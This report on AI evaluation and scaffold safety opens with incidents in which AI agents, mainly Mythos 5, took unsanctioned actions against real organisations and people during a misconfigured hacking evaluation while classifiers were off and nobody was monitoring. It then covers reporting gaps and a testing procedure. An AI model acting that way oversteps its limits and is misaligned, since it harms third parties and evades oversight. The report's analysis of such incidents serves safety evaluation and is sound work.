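Isolation also failed in Anthropic's evaluations. The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April.

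AISI's own incident is the most informative because AISI published the number of runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted a hacking challenge across 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Nine of the 10 involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

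Several elements of the configuration contributed:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access, so they did not need to escape from the test environment to reach real targets.
- The developers' cyber classifiers were off.
- Nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. The unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when a general security alert exposed it.
- In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope.

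The faulty prompt can't fully explain this behavior, because some agents did the same thing with the right instructions. The limits in the prompt were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI did not specifically tell the agents to avoid using the open internet in the attack or manipulating people. Li and Zhao describe this problem of unstated permissions.

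Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in 9 of 43 runs, but this 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often it does so. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, and most of the 19 actions came from one long series by a single agent. The 43 runs therefore provide much less information than 43 separate trials would. They also all involved the same kind of challenge, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

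For the other two incidents, the figures above don't include the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, so it's impossible to calculate even a rough rate. People can also only disclose incidents they notice, and AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. The lack of clear reports from ordinary use is only weak evidence that nothing similar happens there.

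The incidents also don't show how much each element contributed, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with one element changed. Without internet access, AISI's agents could not have contacted anyone outside, but they might still have tried. An experiment could use a simulated internet and separately vary the classifiers, the stated limits and the number of agents. AISI's later test of Astra gives a rate for one such configuration, so repeating it with one change would give a useful comparison.

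A single incident can disprove a claim that something will not happen. AISI had allowed internet access because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. That configuration was reasonably safe with those models but became dangerous with the next generation, and AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

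## What evaluators report and what standards require

A reader can judge whether a test score applies to a product only if the evaluator has published the configuration that produced it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often researchers publish it. They found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested named language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They could get the full text of 4,766 of these, and used a language model to search each one for details of the test.

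Only 18.4% of these papers gave the date of the test. Most (71.9%) described how the researchers prompted the model. But of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to them, and reports of scaffolding were also rare. Of the 3,052 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could work out which configuration details applied, 36 (1.2%) gave all of them. That share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those published in 2026.

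The audit counted silence as a failure to report, so a paper that used a plain chat window and didn't mention tools would lower the score. The figures therefore don't show that 94% of papers used a tool without reporting it. They also come from tests of ability, about half of them medical, and safety researchers may report more. Gringras co-wrote the audit, so it isn't independent of the main scaffold study, but Ko and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 159 papers from leading medical journals. Of those papers, 96.9% gave the model version, about half gave the date, and 6.3% stated whether the model could search the web.

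Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, with one item for tools and another for scaffolding. They want journals to reject papers that omit any of three core items: the exact model version, the kind of system the conclusions are about, and whether reasoning was on. Researchers could report all three without saying whether the model ran in a scaffold.

### Safety results for deployed agents

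Companies that sell agents publish even less about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documents 30 widely used agents from public information available by the end of 2025. Nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few model families operate in many different scaffolds.

Of 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found that only four had an agent-specific system card (a public safety document): ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in their paper counts only two. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and documented third-party testing for only three. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the agents have "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of those disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

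A company may run tests and keep the results private, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The counts are also nine months old. Still, a customer who wanted to compare the safety of these agents at the end of 2025 would have had almost no information to use.

It's often unclear who should do the testing. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, customers build an agent by filling in templates and decide whether its actions need approval. HubSpot can't test a configuration that a customer hasn't built yet, and the company that trained the underlying model knows even less about it. On platforms like this, the customer may be the only party able to test the whole system.

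### What standards and safety frameworks cover

According to Gringras, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework to include scaffolds in tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The three developers have not used scaffolds in the tests that produce the bias, truthfulness and refusal scores in their model cards.

A test for dangerous capabilities should use the scaffold that makes the model most capable, but a test of whether a bank's assistant treats customers fairly needs the scaffold that the bank actually uses, even if it works poorly. An evaluator could sensibly leave map-reduce out of a hacking test if other scaffolds work better, but a bank that uses it to split customers' questions would still need to know how the splitting affects the answers. Even good capability tests therefore can't replace scaffolded tests of bias or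 refusal.

According to Gringras, public standards don't require such tests either. AI 800-2, a draft issued in January 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, covers automated benchmark tests of models but doesn't require evaluators to use scaffolds or both response formats. The EU AI Act doesn't require this either. It holds high-risk systems to a general standard of "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity".

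That general wording may still matter, because a company whose scaffold doubles its model's error rate would have trouble calling the result appropriate, whichever test it had run. The Act also leaves much of the detail to other documents, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, so the fact that it doesn't mention scaffolds doesn't settle what developers must do.

Gringras wants three explicit requirements for testing before deployment: running every safety benchmark in both response formats, testing any model meant to work as an agent in at least one scaffold that splits tasks, and checking which instructions reach each model call.

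### Both response formats for every benchmark

The evidence for this proposal is the experiment in which removing the answer options raised safety scores but lowered general-knowledge scores. Gringras concludes that safety scores from only one format are "uninterpretable" and judges that adding the other would take few extra resources.

The extra model calls cost little, but open-ended answers also need a judge. Someone has to check the judge's verdicts against human ones, which takes longer.

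A more serious objection is that the two scores aren't directly comparable, because a program scores one format and a model judge scores the other. Gringras reports an audit of open-ended answers to the bias test that found none that the judge had passed too leniently, but the audit covered only 30 answers and was done by a language model. One remedy would be to replace each chosen letter with the text of that option and have the same judge grade both sets of answers.

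"Uninterpretable" is also too strong, because a multiple-choice score can still show whether a new version of a model does worse than the old one on the same test. A better rule would be to test in the format users will meet, which is usually open-ended, and use the other format as a check. Comparisons between models should include both, since the ranking can depend on the format.

### At least one scaffold that splits tasks

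A developer who tested only direct calls would have missed the losses under map-reduce. Gringras rates the cost of testing for them as medium. Running all 2,617 items through map-reduce, at nearly five calls each, takes about 12,600 calls per model, which a large developer can easily afford.

But nobody can test every scaffold. A company choosing among five models, four scaffolds, three prompt versions and four tool sets has 240 possible configurations. Testing each on the full set of items would take about 628,000 runs, before any repeats. Gringras also wants testing to cover all the architectures that developers and their customers intend to use, which is impossible for a developer that sells access to thousands of other companies.

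A single required scaffold avoids that problem but creates others. A coding assistant that never splits tasks would have to pass a test for a fault that only task-splitting causes, and evaluators would learn nothing about its real tools from the result. Developers who know which scaffold the test uses can also tune their models to it.

The requirement makes more sense as a stress test. Every developer would run the same task-splitting scaffold and publish the results, so customers could see which models perform badly when information is missing. Each customer would then test the configuration it plans to use. A regulator should probably wait for a replication of the map-reduce result before requiring the stress test.

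### Which instructions reach each call

Gringras wants auditors to measure the percentage of safety-critical instructions that reach the last worker calls. The main evidence for this is that map-reduce lost the answer options, which are not safety instructions. The benchmark's general instructions did reach the workers.

The small pilot with the Recursive Language Model scaffold gives more direct support. Most of DeepSeek's sub-calls kept the answer options, but none included the original system prompt. An auditor would have approved this scaffold after checking only for the options, or map-reduce after checking only for the system prompt. The pilot didn't establish that losing the system prompt made the answers less safe.

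Such losses can easily happen by accident because safety instructions share the system prompt with the scaffold's instructions. Gringras points out that developers have no way to mark an instruction so that a scaffold can't override it.

The check takes little effort for anyone who can log the calls, but customers of closed products often can't. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces in only 10 of the 30 agents, and even those may not include the full text that each call received. A rule requiring the check would therefore also have to require vendors to provide the logs.

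A percentage can also mislead. If 19 of 20 instructions reach the model, the figure is 95%, but the missing one might be "never give out a tenant's address". The audit should list each instruction separately. It should also test whether the model obeys the instructions it receives, because models sometimes ignore them.

This proposal has the strongest case of the three because it works for any scaffold and can reveal a fault before anyone has to agree on how to score an answer.

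### The proposed scorecard

Gringras would publish the results in a Scaffold Safety Scorecard, mainly a table of safe rates with a row for each safety property and a column for each configuration. Each score comes with its NNH, and there is deliberately no overall score. A stamp records four checks on the method: whether the evaluators registered their plan, whether graders knew which configuration they were grading, how well graders agreed, and whether the result held up under other reasonable analyses.

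The table is a clear improvement on a single number, but the NNH needs more care. Its formula drops the sign, so a gain of 7 points and a loss of 7 points both give an NNH of 14. It is also unstable for small effects. ReAct's NNH is 133, but the interval for its risk difference is consistent with values from about 83 to 500. A scorecard should print the interval and omit the NNH where the scaffold helped or the direction of the effect is uncertain.

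The colours have a similar weakness, because a cell is green if the estimated fall is no more than 2 points, even if the test was too small to rule out a much larger fall. A developer who tested fewer items could therefore get a green cell by luck.

### A minimum procedure for one deployment

Suppose a housing association wants an assistant that can answer tenants' emails and book repairs. The scaffold splits each email into questions, worker models search the tenants' handbook for answers, and a final model call writes the reply. The association is choosing between two models, A and B. All the results below are invented.

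The first step is to record the configuration: the exact model versions, the date, the reasoning settings, every prompt in the scaffold, the tools and their permissions, the token limits and the safeguards. Without this record, nobody could later tell what had changed.

Staff then write 600 test emails in three sets of 200. A reply counts as safe in the first set if it states the tenancy rules correctly, in the second if it makes no unfounded assumptions about the tenant, and in the third if it doesn't refuse an ordinary request. Each model answers every email both in the scaffold and in a direct call. The direct call includes the relevant handbook chapter, because otherwise the comparison would mostly measure the value of having the handbook. Staff also rerun some emails in the same configuration to see how often verdicts change by chance.

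For repairs, the baseline is a minimal loop with the same booking tool, connected to a copy of the booking system. Staff count wrong bookings, refusals and plain failures separately.

Next, staff log the input text of every call in 50 runs. They find that with model A, workers often receive questions about notice periods without the person's type of tenancy. Staff also read every reply whose verdict differs between the scaffold and the direct call, plus a random sample of the rest, to check for mistakes by the scoring program or judge.

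The change in the safe rate depends on how many of the $n$ emails went from safe to unsafe ($b$) and from unsafe to safe ($c$). With its standard error, it is

$$RD = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

and the 95% interval is roughly $RD \pm 1.96\,SE$.

| Model | Property | Direct | Scaffold | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Change in pp (95% interval) | NNH |
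|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct rules | 90.0% | 80.0% | 24 | 4 | −10.0 (−15.0 to −5.0) | 10 |
| A | No unfounded assumptions | 95.0% | 94.0% | 5 | 3 | −1.0 (−3.8 to +1.8) | Uncertain |
| A | No needless refusal | 80.0% | 86.0% | 4 | 16 | +6.0 (+1.7 to +10.3) | None (gain) |
| B | Correct rules | 85.0% | 84.0% | 9 | 7 | −1.0 (−4.9 to +2.9) | Uncertain |
| B | No unfounded assumptions | 94.0% | 86.5% | 18 | 3 | −7.5 (−11.9 to −3.1) | 13 |
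| B | No needless refusal | 88.0% | 89.0% | 5 | 7 | +1.0 (−2.4 to +4.4) | Uncertain |

The scaffold lowers the two models' scores by similar amounts on average, 1.7 points for A and 2.5 for B, but they get worse in different ways. A gives tenants more wrong information, while B makes more unfounded assumptions about them. The association might well prefer A because, judging by the logs, A's problem seems to have a cause that the association can fix.

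The uncertain results don't show that the scaffold is harmless. In Gringras's data, 14.8% of paired verdicts changed between a direct call and a scaffold. At that rate, a test needs about 1,000 items per property for a 90% interval centred on zero to fit within ±2 points. If a small organisation can't write that many items, it should report how large a loss its test could have missed.

To fix A, the association sends the full email to every worker. It then repeats the test with some new emails, since a fix might work only on the old ones.

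After launch, changing a prompt's wording calls for at least a new trace and a rerun of the emails whose verdicts had changed before. A new model version, a new tool or a wider permission, such as letting the assistant cancel repairs as well as book them, calls for the full test. With a new tool or wider permission, the booking tests also need new tasks.
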